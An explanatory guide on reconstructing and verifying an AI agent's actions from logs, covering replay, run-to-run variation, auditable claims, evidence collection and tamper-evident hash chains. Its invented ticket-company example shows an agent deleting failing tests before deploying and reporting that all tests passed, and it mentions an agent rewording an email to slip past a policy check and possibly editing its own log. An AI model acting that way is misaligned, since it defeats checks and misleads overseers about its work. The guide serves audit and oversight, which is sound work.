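# Rebuilding and Checking the Timeline of an AI Agent's Actions from Its Logs

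## What it means to replay a log without running the agent again

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work toward a goal. Depending on the tools, it can search a database, edit files, send email or issue a refund, often over many steps that nobody watches. Auditors, engineers investigating an outage or customers disputing a charge usually ask about those steps after the agent has finished. The only record is then whatever the software around the agent stored while it ran.

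An investigator can often use such records to rebuild a timeline, an ordered list of events in which each entry points to the record that supports it. The investigator has to start from the log because rerunning the program on the same input and watching what it does, which can work for ordinary software, mostly fails for agents.

### One email and its records

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a message to a colleague. The model produces text that includes a structured request to use an email tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The model cannot send the email itself, so a program around it, called the harness, passes the request to the email tool, waits for the result, and puts it into the model's next input. The request, including its arguments, and the result together make up one tool call. The model then writes a closing message, perhaps "I have sent the email."

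Each component leaves something different behind:

| Component | Its part in the email | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the request and the closing message | Only text, which survives if the harness saves it |
| Harness | Carries the request to the tool and the result back | Usually the main log: inputs, requests, results, times |
| Email tool | Hands the message to a mail server | A result such as "accepted", and perhaps a log of its own |
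| Mail gateway | Delivers or rejects the message | A delivery record outside the control of agent and harness |

A transcript is the stored sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the harness keeps it, reasoning text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of a test run from its outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. In its example, a flight-booking agent's last message reports that a flight is booked. Confirming that the reservation exists requires checking the booking database, because the transcript may accurately record what the model wrote even if no reservation was made.

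Stored text is also easy to edit, which is why so much of the procedure relies on digests. A digest is a short value that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from data of any length. The same data always gives the same digest, and in practice changing even one letter gives a different one. Somebody who noted a log's digest on Monday can recompute it on Friday and compare the two. A match means that the log has not changed since Monday, though it may already have been inaccurate then.

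It also matters what the digest was computed from. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper on software that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, follows an email request much like the one above. Three versions of the request differ in trivial ways, such as one listing its fields in another order and one having a stray space after the body and an empty extra field. The software rewrites all three into one standard form before it computes the digest, so they share a digest. This helps with recognising the same action in several places, but an auditor who wants to know whether someone changed the original text needs a digest of that text, not of the standard form.

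### Three activities under one name

People who work on agents use "replay" for at least three activities, which differ in what actually runs.

One kind of replay is re-execution, in which someone runs a live model again from the recorded inputs or a saved intermediate state. The model writes new text and sends new requests to the tools. If the email tool is still connected to the mail server, it sends a second email.

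In another kind of replay, a run with stored responses, the program around the model executes again but receives the model's old answers from the log instead of calling the model. Engineers use this to check whether a change to their own code broke something, without paying for model calls. Ideally the log supplies the tools' answers too, but it may not. In *NovaFabric*, a September 2026 paper on a recorder for agent runs, Seyedkazemi Ardebili found that the recorder's stored-response mode replaced the model's answers but still sent tool calls to the live environment.

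During log replay, no part of the agent runs, so there are no model calls or outside actions. An auditor steps through the stored records in order and recomputes what follows from them, such as whether the digests match, what a file contained after the third edit, or whether the refund in the request equals the refund in the result.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili distinguishes testing an agent by running it again from reconstructing a recorded run from sealed evidence. One of the recorder's modes is meant for auditors, and its description begins "Execute nothing." Fatmi takes nearly the same position under the heading "Replay Is Not Re-execution", requiring that replay invoke no tools, change no state and not run the model's reasoning again. Fatmi's own replay is narrower, because it recomputes whether a given set of rules would have allowed a recorded action, but these conditions are a good test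 for any procedure called replay. A run that uses stored responses but lets one tool call through to the real mail server would fail that test.

Both authors built the software they describe. Many papers, including the two that supply the measurements below, use "replay" differently, to mean a fresh run with a live model.

### Why the auditor does not simply run it again

The first obstacle is the randomness in how language models produce text. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software normally draws one at random. One different word early on can lead to a different search, then a different result, then a different plan. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw, and at zero the software takes the most probable fragment each time. This makes runs more repeatable, but if the model runs on a provider's servers,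 the provider can still change the weights or the routing of requests without notice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), an October technical report on a later release of the same recorder, describes running the agent again under these conditions as "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

The agent's surroundings have also changed since the original run. Looking up a customer's risk profile in October may return something different from the same lookup in March, as Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents*, and the final answer may not show which information the agent used. An auditor could try to restore everything, including the prompts, the tool versions, the documents the agent retrieved, and the state of every database it touched. That may be feasible for a short run in a closed test environment, but not for an agent that spent a week on the open internet.

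Rerunning the agent can also repeat its actions. Refunds, bank transfers, password revocations and software deployments take effect each time they happen, so a rerun that reaches the payment tool makes the payment again. Fake tools remove this danger, but variation between runs is still a problem. A fake tool can return the logged response to a request from the original run, but if the new run makes a request that the original never made, the log has no response to return.

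The model may also be unavailable. Providers retire hosted models, and an outside auditor may never have had access to an internal one.

None of this would matter much if agents did roughly the same thing every time. Khatchadourian examined 2,957 recorded runs to see how consistently agents behaved on two synthetic financial tasks. In the first, they triaged alerts about suspicious transactions, using tools for sanctions checks, customer profiles and risk scores. In the second, they handled faulty data records and could look up reference values and earlier fixes, test a repair, apply it, or pass the case to a human. The runs used seven models, from small ones on local machines to Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's service, and each model handled a given case either three or eight times.

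On the data task, one model reached the same decision in every run on 84% of its cases, but it called the same sequence of tools in every run on only 26%. For most cases, a rerun would therefore probably have repeated the original decision, correct or not, but it might have called different tools or called them in a different order. On some alerts, the runs called the tools in the same order but reached different decisions. A perfect score for repeating the tool sequence can be misleading, since IBM's Granite 3.3 scored 100% on the alerts by never calling a tool.

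These figures describe particular setups, not agents in general. The cases are artificial, the study analyzes existing runs, and eight runs are less likely to all agree than three. The study also compares only tool names, so two runs that send different queries to the same tool count as identical. Earlier versions of the paper included a pooled correlation, and the September NovaFabric paper cites the work for the claim that repeatability and accuracy show no detectable link. The current version has dropped that correlation, so the claim should carry no weight.

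A later experiment went further. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, gave a hundred cases of the same two kinds to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, three times each, and this time kept the arguments and results of every tool call. The score for a case is the share of its three runs that match the most common version:

| Model | Final decision | Tool names in order | Names, arguments and results |
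|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is one third, because every run at least matches itself. Claude Sonnet 5's 45% is therefore near the minimum, and it implies that the model followed exactly the same path all three times on at most about 18% of its cases. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same arguments, so the variation began with the models. Live databases would presumably add more variation.

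Some of the variation is harmless, since an exact comparison counts a reworded explanation as a new path, but other differences may matter. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and passed the case to a human each time. In the first run, its search through earlier fixes returned nothing. In the other two, a slightly different search term brought up an entry recording 50 earlier cases, all of which had gone to a human. If an auditor had only the first run's final decision and ran the agent again, the rerun would very likely reach the same decision, but it might well show the agent following precedent when the original run had found none.

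The settings recorded in a log can also be wrong. In older runs that Khatchadourian also analysed, the logs for the Claude models listed a temperature of zero, but the actual requests had left the setting out. Anyone who repeated those runs with the logged settings would have done so under different conditions.

In some setups, a rerun does reproduce the original. Two small models on local hardware, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, worked through a reconciliation task eight times per case, and in every usable case all eight runs were identical, down to the arguments and the final text. But each case required the same four lookups, which leaves an agent little room to vary. When runs differ, re-execution is still useful for estimating how often an agent would do a certain thing, ideally in a sealed environment. It cannot establish whether the agent sent a particular email on a particular day.

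### What the auditor asks of the records

That leaves the records, which bring doubts of their own. The procedure takes these up in a fixed order, because there is little point in comparing two logs if someone has rewritten one of them, or in looking for gaps before the events are in sequence. For the email, the questions are these:

1. Are the records unaltered? The auditor recomputes the digest of the harness's log and compares it with a value that somebody else kept.
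2. In what order did things happen? The harness and the mail gateway each stamp their entries with their own clock, and the gateway's delivery may appear to come before the agent's request.
3. Do the records agree with each other? The recipient in the tool call should be the recipient in the gateway's delivery record.
4. What is missing? The gateway may hold a message that matches no tool call, or the closing message may report an email for which there is no tool call and no delivery.

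## Setting the question and securing the records

Before asking those questions, an auditor needs the records and a clear idea of what to establish from them. Statements about agents are often too vague to check, and some of the relevant logs may disappear within days.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A company that sells concert tickets lets a coding agent work on its refund software from 22:00 on 14 September 2026 to 06:00 the next morning (all times are UTC). The agent can edit code, run tests and deploy (put a new version of the software into service for customers). In the morning the developers find a short report from the agent: "Deployed the refund fix to production after approval. All tests passed." On 16 September customers start complaining about wrong refunds. On 17 September an auditor arrives, and the company wants to know whether the agent's report was true.

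Three logs cover that night. The harness log records the agent's tool calls and their results, and is stored on the agent's own machine, which the development team runs. The security team runs an approval service that logs each request and the answer of a signed-in engineer. The infrastructure team runs a network gateway that all traffic from the agent's machine must pass through. Its log records the time, destination and size of every connection but not the content, because the traffic is encrypted.

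### From a report to a checkable claim

"After approval" is hard to check because it can describe different sequences of events. An engineer may have written "looks fine, go ahead" in a chat window, and the agent may then have changed the code again. Or the agent may have deployed twice with only one approval. "All tests passed" is even less precise. It could refer to the tests the agent chose to run, to a version of the code from before its last edit, or to the tests left after the agent deleted two that kept failing.

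Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes a remedy. A claim about an agent is auditable when somebody has specified four things:

- the policy that the actions should meet, and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

"Our agent is safe" does not meet this definition. Neither does "Every action is logged", which operators like to put into documentation and sales answers, because it doesn't specify which actions count, how much detail is recorded, or who writes the log. To make the second claim checkable, Zhao would have the operator record every external action with its arguments and a correlation identifier, a value shared by all records of the same action in different logs. The auditor then matches these entries,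 in both directions, against an independent record that every such action must reach. Even a perfect match would not rule out that some action bypassed every recorded path.

A commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier. For the overnight report, the two claims might look like this.

| Element | "Deployed after approval" | "All tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | D-4, version 2: before each deployment to production, a signed-in engineer approves it in the approval service, and the approval names the commit | T-1, version 5: the full test suite runs on the commit that goes into production, every test passes, and the agent removes or disables none |
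| Actions and period | Every deployment to production by the agent, 14 September 22:00 to 15 September 06:00 | The last test run before each of those deployments |
| Records and writers | Harness log (harness), approval log (approval service), connection log (gateway) | Harness log (harness), version history (repository, from commits the agent made) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one deployment that lacks an earlier approval for the same commit, if the approval log is complete. Supported if the records cover every deployment and each has its approval | Contradicted by one failed or removed test, or by a deployment without a test run. Supported if records also rule out false or missing results |

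Zhao's decision rule for claims of this kind, in which every action in scope must meet a policy, has three possible outcomes.

- *Contradicted*: the required records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists in something being absent, such as an approval, then the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions meets the policy.
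- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

The rule deliberately requires more evidence to support the first claim than to refute it. One unapproved deployment refutes the claim, however many other records are missing, but supporting it takes evidence about the whole night. Zhao gives proofs of this, which belong with the treatment of missing events. If part of the approval log is missing, the auditor can't report a violation, because the missing part may have contained the approval. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the claim.

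Before reading any of the records, the auditor can tell from the right-hand column of the table that the records from that night might contradict the test claim but will do little to support it. The agent ran its tests on its own machine, so no traffic went through the gateway and the approval service had nothing to record. Apart from the version history, whose contents the agent supplied, everything known about the test results comes from the harness.

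Zhao adapted the scheme from financial and other assurance work, where practitioners check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained before they accept an engagement. The order also matters when checking an agent's actions. If a company settles the rule only after someone has found an unapproved deployment, it can excuse the deployment by deciding that urgent fixes never needed approval.

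Making a claim checkable usually makes it narrower, too. The left-hand column doesn't cover deployments to test servers or anything a developer did by hand that night, so a "supported" verdict on this claim shouldn't be used, in a sales brochure for example, to support the original sentence. A verdict on a policy also doesn't settle who is legally liable. Zhao did not test the method, and the paper's worked case, about an agent that sends email, is also invented. Whether auditors who use the worksheet reach better verdicts is unknown. Still, filling in the four rows takes about an hour, and the row on records also serves as a list of what to collect.

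### Where the records are

The three overnight logs are a convenient selection. An auditor of a real agent would look in at least six places.

| Source | Who writes it | What it can show | How soon it may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | The harness, usually on a machine the operator controls | Inputs, tool calls, results, the model's messages | With the machine: a temporary one may take its log along when it shuts down |
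| Model provider's log | The provider | Requests as they reached the model and the text it returned | By contract: often days or weeks, and under some contracts the provider keeps nothing |
| Tool and server logs | Whoever runs the tool or the server | The effect of an action: a row changed, a payment made, a version installed | By size or age: a busy server may overwrite old entries within days |
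| Network gateway or firewall | The network team | Time, destination and volume of traffic; the content only if the gateway decrypts it | Often first of all |
| File and version history | The file system and the repository, from what the agent saves | The contents of files after each saved change | Unsaved states at once; commits last until someone rewrites the history and cleans up |
| Approvals | An approval service, or the harness if the user confirms in the agent's own window | Who approved what, and when | Varies; a confirmation in the agent's window goes with the harness log |

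Most of the last column depends on settings, so the auditor can rely only on figures from the system in question. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* gives one practitioner's account of which records disappear first. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigations of employees who used AI services without permission. She says the firewall's records of outgoing connections to those services are likely to go first, and are frequently gone by the time her team arrives. Her cases concern chat services more than agents with harnesses, and she doesn't say how many hours the records last, but the ticket company needs the same kind of record from its gateway.

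She also reports that many times companies promised logs, then came back three days later to say that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. An auditor who is told that "the gateway logs everything" should therefore immediately ask to see one entry from the night in question.

Two of the sources are easy to overrate. The program that makes a Git commit supplies the author's name and the date, and here that program ran on the agent's machine, so the repository is not an independent record of what happened to the code. The agent's configuration (the list of its tools, the setting that turns on approval) is worth copying, but it shows only what the agent could do. The auditor needs records of the run to establish what it did, a distinction that Zhao also draws.

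The provider's log deserves more attention than it gets, because it is one of the few records of the model's output that the operator cannot edit. Some providers also return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the full text, if it was kept, is only on the provider's servers. Getting the log takes a written request and probably some time.

### Taking the copy

To stop records from being deleted, the auditor first asks whoever runs each system to switch off log rotation, expiry rules in cloud storage and any cleanup scripts, starting with the source whose records are deleted soonest. For the ticket company, this is the gateway. The auditor must also decide whether to leave the agent's machine running. If it stays on, the agent or a developer may overwrite something, and if it is turned off, everything held only in memory is lost. Taking a snapshot of the running machine, where the technology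 allows it, avoids this choice. Either way, neither the agent nor the developers who wrote the code under suspicion should still be able to write to the agent's log.

The auditor then copies the records through an account that can read but not change them. The copy should be of the stored files rather than a dashboard's display, since dashboards filter entries, shorten long ones and convert times to the viewer's time zone. It should also start before the period in the claim and end after it, because a midnight deployment may have been approved the afternoon before, and a clock that is twenty minutes slow can put events' timestamps outside that period. It helps to write down the machine's clock time and the correct time while still at the machine, because nobody can measure the difference later.

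Next, the auditor computes a digest of each file on the original system and again on the copy. If the two agree, the copying lost nothing. All digests go into a manifest, a list of the collected files with enough detail that a stranger could tell what each one is. For the overnight example, part of it might read:

| File | Writer | Exported by | Period covered | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
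| harness.jsonl | Harness | Auditor, from a snapshot | 14 Sept 21:58 to 15 Sept 06:03 | 7c1e09d4 |
| approvals.csv | Approval service | Security team, auditor watching | 13 Sept 00:00 to 16 Sept 00:00 | b20f5a63 |
| gateway.log | Network gateway | Infrastructure team | 14 Sept 20:00 to 15 Sept 08:00 | e3b0c442 |

The manifest lists writer and exporter separately because they are often different people with different interests. If the development team had selected and sent the entries, the digest would cover only the entries it chose. The digest in the last line begins with e3b0c442, as the SHA-256 digest of an empty file always does, so the gateway export is empty. In the example, someone had mistyped the year in the export request, and a second attempt returns the full log. If the auditor had filed the empty export and only opened it three weeks later, the log might no longer have been available.

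The manifest also gets a digest, which the auditor gives to people outside the dispute, such as the company's lawyers and the customer's. This one short value covers every file on the list, because swapping a log would change that log's digest, which would change the manifest and therefore the manifest's digest.

Finally, the custody record states who held the copy, when, where they kept it, and to whom they passed it. One copy goes into sealed storage, and all analysis happens on another. These precautions matter most when the result is unwelcome and the other side asks who could have altered the files.

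None of this shows whether the records were changed before they were collected. The harness log sat for more than two days on a machine where several people, and possibly the agent, had write permission. If someone removed a line on the afternoon of 15 September, the auditor computed the 17 September digest from the shortened file. To check for changes during those two days, the auditor needs a digest that somebody computed before them, or at least a log designed to make changes detectable, such as a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it.

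### What the entries have to contain

Even an exact copy of a log is of little use if the entries lack necessary details. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that queries a database. The log records that a call took place, but not the query or the data returned. They call such an action covered but not recoverable. They propose a separate measure for each property, and the two can differ widely for the same log: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all, and the share of required fields that survive for each recorded action.

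Suppose that in the overnight case the harness had logged "deploy, success" without the arguments. The approval log shows that an engineer approved a particular commit, and the gateway shows a connection to the deployment server at about the right time. These records are equally consistent with the agent deploying the approved commit and with it making a further change after the approval and deploying that. Checking compliance with the policy requires comparing the approved commit with the deployed one, but the records contain only the approved one.

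Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition about any rule that a program could check. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide the rule. If some field in *F* is absent from every record that could have supplied it, the rule is undecidable from the log. For policy D-4, *F* contains the approved commit, the deployed commit, the two times, the target and the identity of the approver. If a commit is missing, more entries about other things don't make up for it. But a field missing from one record may be in another. For example, the deployment server may have logged which version it installed. This is a good reason to collect tool and server logs even when the harness log looks complete.

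For a reconstruction, then, each entry needs at least:

- the identity and version of the agent and the model
- the time, and whose clock supplied it
- the tool, the full arguments and the full result, including errors
- a correlation identifier that recurs in the other logs
- for approvals, who approved exactly what
- the component that wrote the entry

The log should also include failed attempts. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was routine or the agent reworded it to get around the check.

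Not all published proposals go this far. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions. Its July version requires audit records to contain at least the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the resource or tool, the action requested and the decision on it, the time with a correlation identifier, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and later revocations with their cause. It does not require the action's arguments. Zhao found the same gap in the September version.

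The omission may be deliberate. Arguments contain customer names, account numbers and message texts, so logging them creates a liability. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, addresses this by forbidding raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a digest of its parameters, and anyone who wants the originals has to keep them in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier.

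An investigator can use a digest of the arguments to confirm a guess, but can't recover the text from it. If the ticket company's deployment tool took only a commit and the word "production", the auditor could compute the digest for each commit in the repository and look for a match. If the call also contained a free-text comment, this would work only if the auditor had the comment's exact text. A log of digests therefore works well as long as the originals survive in a separate store, and that store belongs on the list of things to secure on day one. In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) describes a signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a companion record that commits to the digest of the request that was sent. Comparing the two would answer the ticket company's question directly, but the auditor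 would still need the request itself to read its contents.

Sharif's format includes a field, missing from most logs, that states whether an entry was written before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, the format requires two entries for any action with external effects, one beforehand recording the decision to allow it and one afterwards recording the outcome. The earlier entry matters for checking a claim such as "deployed after approval", because an entry written afterwards cannot show that anything held the agent back. Sharif goes too far in treating the earlier entry as proof, because a dishonest or faulty log writer could fill in the field wrongly. The format's optional timestamp from an outside service would be better evidence. Recording the decision beforehand need not slow an agent down much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and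 writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### What law and standards require

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs, and they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

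None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation has postponed them. It was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's summary. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. Documents from before the summer still give the old dates, as do a few later ones, including Sharif's August revision, which also places the six-month minimum in Article 12.

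The ticket company's agent probably falls outside both groups, since writing refund software is not in itself a high-risk use. The company's settings and contracts therefore determine how long its logs are kept. For a high-risk system, the duty in Articles 19 and 26 covers logs that the AI system generates automatically. On a plain reading, this excludes the log of a firewall or an approval service, so nobody may be required to keep the records most useful for checking the agent's own log. Zhao points out that Article 12 also doesn't say which records would settle a given claim. It sets concrete minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

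The technical standards meant to fill in the detail are nearly finished. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. According to Zhao, it has been at ISO stage 50.20, the start of the formal vote on the final draft, since 28 August 2026. Such votes normally take eight weeks, so publication before late October is unlikely. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, lists a European version as a final draft. A separate European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was still under approval on 29 September. For now, vendors can claim compliance only with drafts of these standards. Sharif's format includes a mapping to ISO/IEC 24970 but describes the standard as one on life-cycle processes, so the mapping deserves little trust.

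The other source is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works through Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, and which expire after six months and are not binding. A draft's weight therefore depends a good deal on its status. The IETF's page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues shows that a working group on the identity of software systems has adopted it and continues it under a new name, AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The July text requires operators to keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and permissions afterwards, and to make those records tamper-evident. It lets each operator's security policy set how long to keep them.

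The same text contains a rule that bears on the overnight report. A user's confirmation in the agent's own window counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. A company that followed this rule could not rely on "go ahead" in a chat, and the auditor would go straight to the approval service's log.

Sharif's draft, by contrast, is listed on its IETF page as an individual submission, with no working group behind it. It recommends keeping records for twelve months for high-risk systems and six for others. It also recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records at or above a certain trust level. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, builds this separation into its design. The platform that operates the log signs the entries, and the agent has no access to the key. In May 2026, participants in an IETF mailing-list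 exchange that included Sweeney (2026) proposed a working group dedicated to auditing agents.

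## Checking that the records have not been changed

The auditor's digests from 17 September do not cover two days of the ticket company's log. Checking those days requires an earlier digest that someone computed from the log and stored where nobody able to edit the log could reach it.

The techniques for producing such values are older than AI agents. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta published a way of timestamping digital documents that made backdating difficult. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey described audit logs whose older entries an intruder could not rewrite without being detected. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, addressed the harder case in which the log's own operator might tamper with it. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that browsers use to check websites' certificates, applies similar ideas on a large scale. The 2026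 papers on agent logs mostly combine these techniques.

### From one digest to a chain

The simplest protection is a single digest of the finished file. If a script had computed the harness log's digest at 06:03, when the agent stopped, and sent it to the security team, the auditor could compare it with the digest of the file collected on 17 September. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, but not where or by how much. The digest also would not detect changes made in the eight hours before 06:03, while the agent was working on the same machine.

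A hash chain improves on both points. The harness computes a digest for each entry as it writes it, and it includes the digest of the preceding entry in the calculation:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, c(e_i))$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, and $c(e_i)$ is its canonical form, the one sequence of bytes that the log's rules allow for that entry. The sign $\|$ means joining the parts end to end, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $h_{i-1}$ is the digest of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value $h_0$. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the word "GENESIS", while *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in long loops, uses a row of zeros. The digest of the last entry is the head of the chain. Each digest covers the one before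 it, so the head depends on every entry in the log.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses almost exactly this formula. Its gateway, which runs on a separate machine, decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds every decision to a chain.

The parts of an entry need clear boundaries when the software joins them. Without boundaries, position 1 followed by "12 tests passed" and position 11 followed by "2 tests passed" both give "112 tests passed", so two different entries share a digest. *Safety Does Not Compose* therefore requires an encoding in which different inputs never produce the same bytes.

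The canonical form prevents the opposite problem, in which one entry produces two digests. JSON, the text format that most harnesses use, doesn't fix the order of its named fields, so the same information can be stored as different bytes, as with the reordered email request in *Faramesh*. If a database returns the fields in another order, an untouched log appears to have been tampered with. A few hundred false alarms would make real tampering very hard to spot.

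*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives the JSON Canonicalization Scheme as an example of rules that fix how an entry is written as bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format instead of JSON, with fixed rules for field order and numbers. Either works if the auditor knows which rules the log's writer followed. Storing the original bytes of each entry would also work, and nobody would have to reproduce them.

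### Four ways to tamper with four entries

Suppose the harness log from the ticket company's night contained only four entries, and the harness had chained them. The digests below are invented and have four hexadecimal digits instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 digest.

| $i$ | Entry | Stored digest $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting value) | 0000 |
| 1 | Save commit A | 5b1e |
| 2 | Run tests on commit A: 2 failed | c804 |
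| 3 | Delete the two failing tests, save commit B | 2fd7 |
| 4 | Deploy commit B to production | 91a6 |

Someone could change entry 2 to read "0 failed" to make the night's results look better. The auditor recomputes the chain from the starting value. Entry 1 still gives 5b1e, but entry 2 now gives 7e33, and the log has c804. If the editor also replaced c804 with 7e33, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 now gives e0b9 where the log has 2fd7. In both cases the auditor learns roughly where the changes begin, but not what the original entry was.

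*Deleting entry 3* leaves entries numbered 1, 2 and 4. The editor can renumber the deployment as entry 3, but its digest, 91a6, was computed from the deleted entry's digest, 2fd7. Recomputing it from entry 2's digest, c804, gives a different result. Kodathala's checking routine reports a gap in the numbers, a wrong predecessor and a wrong digest as separate faults, which helps an auditor tell a lost row from an edited one.

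*Cutting off entry 4* removes the deployment without breaking the chain. The remaining three entries have the right numbers and digests, because they are exactly what the log contained before the deployment. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens genome-editing plans, including those that AI agents draw up, and keeps a chained log of its decisions. The paper notes that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain" and concludes that the auditor needs the head and the number of entries from a source outside the log.

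Ojewale and colleagues claim that an auditor who recomputes their chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The claim is wrong for truncation unless the auditor also has an outside value to compare with. Their design allows for such a value, but the basic library doesn't depend on it.

The last option is *rewriting the whole chain*. The editor changes entry 2 and then recomputes every digest from there on, which gives 7e33, e0b9 and 4d58. A short script can do this for thousands of entries in well under a second. The resulting chain is valid, even though its account of the night is false. Both Kodathala and Ali et al. concede that their logs, taken alone, offer no protection against an administrator who does this.

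Now suppose that at 06:05 the harness had sent the security team a checkpoint consisting of the count and the head: 4 entries, 91a6.

| Tampering | Entry numbers | Recomputed digests | Checkpoint (4 entries, 91a6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter entry 2 | In order | Mismatch at entry 2 | Recomputed head is 4d58 |
| Delete entry 3 | Gap after 2 | Mismatch at the deployment | Only 3 entries |
| Cut off entry 4 | In order | All match | Only 3 entries, head 2fd7 |
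| Rewrite the chain | In order | All match | Head is 4d58 |

The checkpoint exposes all four, but the chain is still useful. With an ordinary edit, the auditor can use the chain to find the damaged place. The chain also lets the harness issue a new checkpoint at any moment, covering everything written up to then, without rereading the whole log.

### Keys and signatures

Adding a secret key to the calculation makes the rewrite harder. *Safety Does Not Compose* uses an HMAC as the function $H$, which produces a digest that nobody can compute without the key. An editor who can write to the file but doesn't have the key can no longer produce the digests 7e33, e0b9 and 4d58. Truncation still works, because it requires no new digests.

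If the harness keeps the key in a file that the agent can read, the agent can rewrite the log as easily as before. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme replaces the key after every entry with a new one derived from it by a one-way function, then destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at midnight finds only the midnight key and can't use it to forge entries from 23:00. Entries written after the takeover can't serve as evidence, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their own recorder.

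An HMAC has another drawback in a dispute between companies. Checking it requires the same key as producing it, so a customer who can verify the ticket company's log can also forge it. With a digital signature, the company signs the head with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign.

An operator who holds the private key can rewrite the log and sign the new head, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. The signature becomes useful once somebody else has kept the earlier signed head. For example, a customer might receive "4 entries, 91a6" with the company's signature on 15 September. If the company presents a log that ends in 4d58 two weeks later, it can't claim that the customer made up the first value.

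The later a record is signed, the less the signature proves. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a record cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand. If the ticket company signed its harness log on 17 September, the signature would add only the company's name to what the auditor's digest already established, and the log would still have been unprotected for two days.

A signature also covers exact bytes, so the auditor has to keep the original file and can't verify a signed log from a screenshot. Kodathala tested this with a receipt meant for users to forward to one another. An ordinary signature on the receipt's image file verified on the untouched file but failed after every resize, screenshot, crop and JPEG recompression in the test. Kodathala's solution, a QR code containing an HMAC, verified 94% of the time on average across eight kinds of handling.

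It is worth asking the operator directly where the signing key is stored, since operators may not volunteer this. Ali and colleagues report that the released version of their software signs documents with a development key held in the same process as the program whose decisions it certifies. They mark such documents as unauthenticated inside the signed text, so that nobody can remove the marker, and they recommend keeping the key in separate hardware or a separate service for real use.

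### Checking one entry without the whole log

To verify a chain up to its head, an auditor needs every entry, or at least every entry's digest. This is awkward when the system has been running for a long time, or when the ticket company wants to show a customer one refund without handing over the rest of that night's log. Crosby and Wallach considered a log with 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event belongs to that log might take an 800 MB extract from a hash chain, but their prototype needed only 3 KB.

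They used a variant of the Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs. For the four entries, let $L_1$ to $L_4$ be the digests of the individual entries. The log computes

$$P = H(L_1 \,\|\, L_2), \qquad Q = H(L_3 \,\|\, L_4), \qquad R = H(P \,\|\, Q)$$

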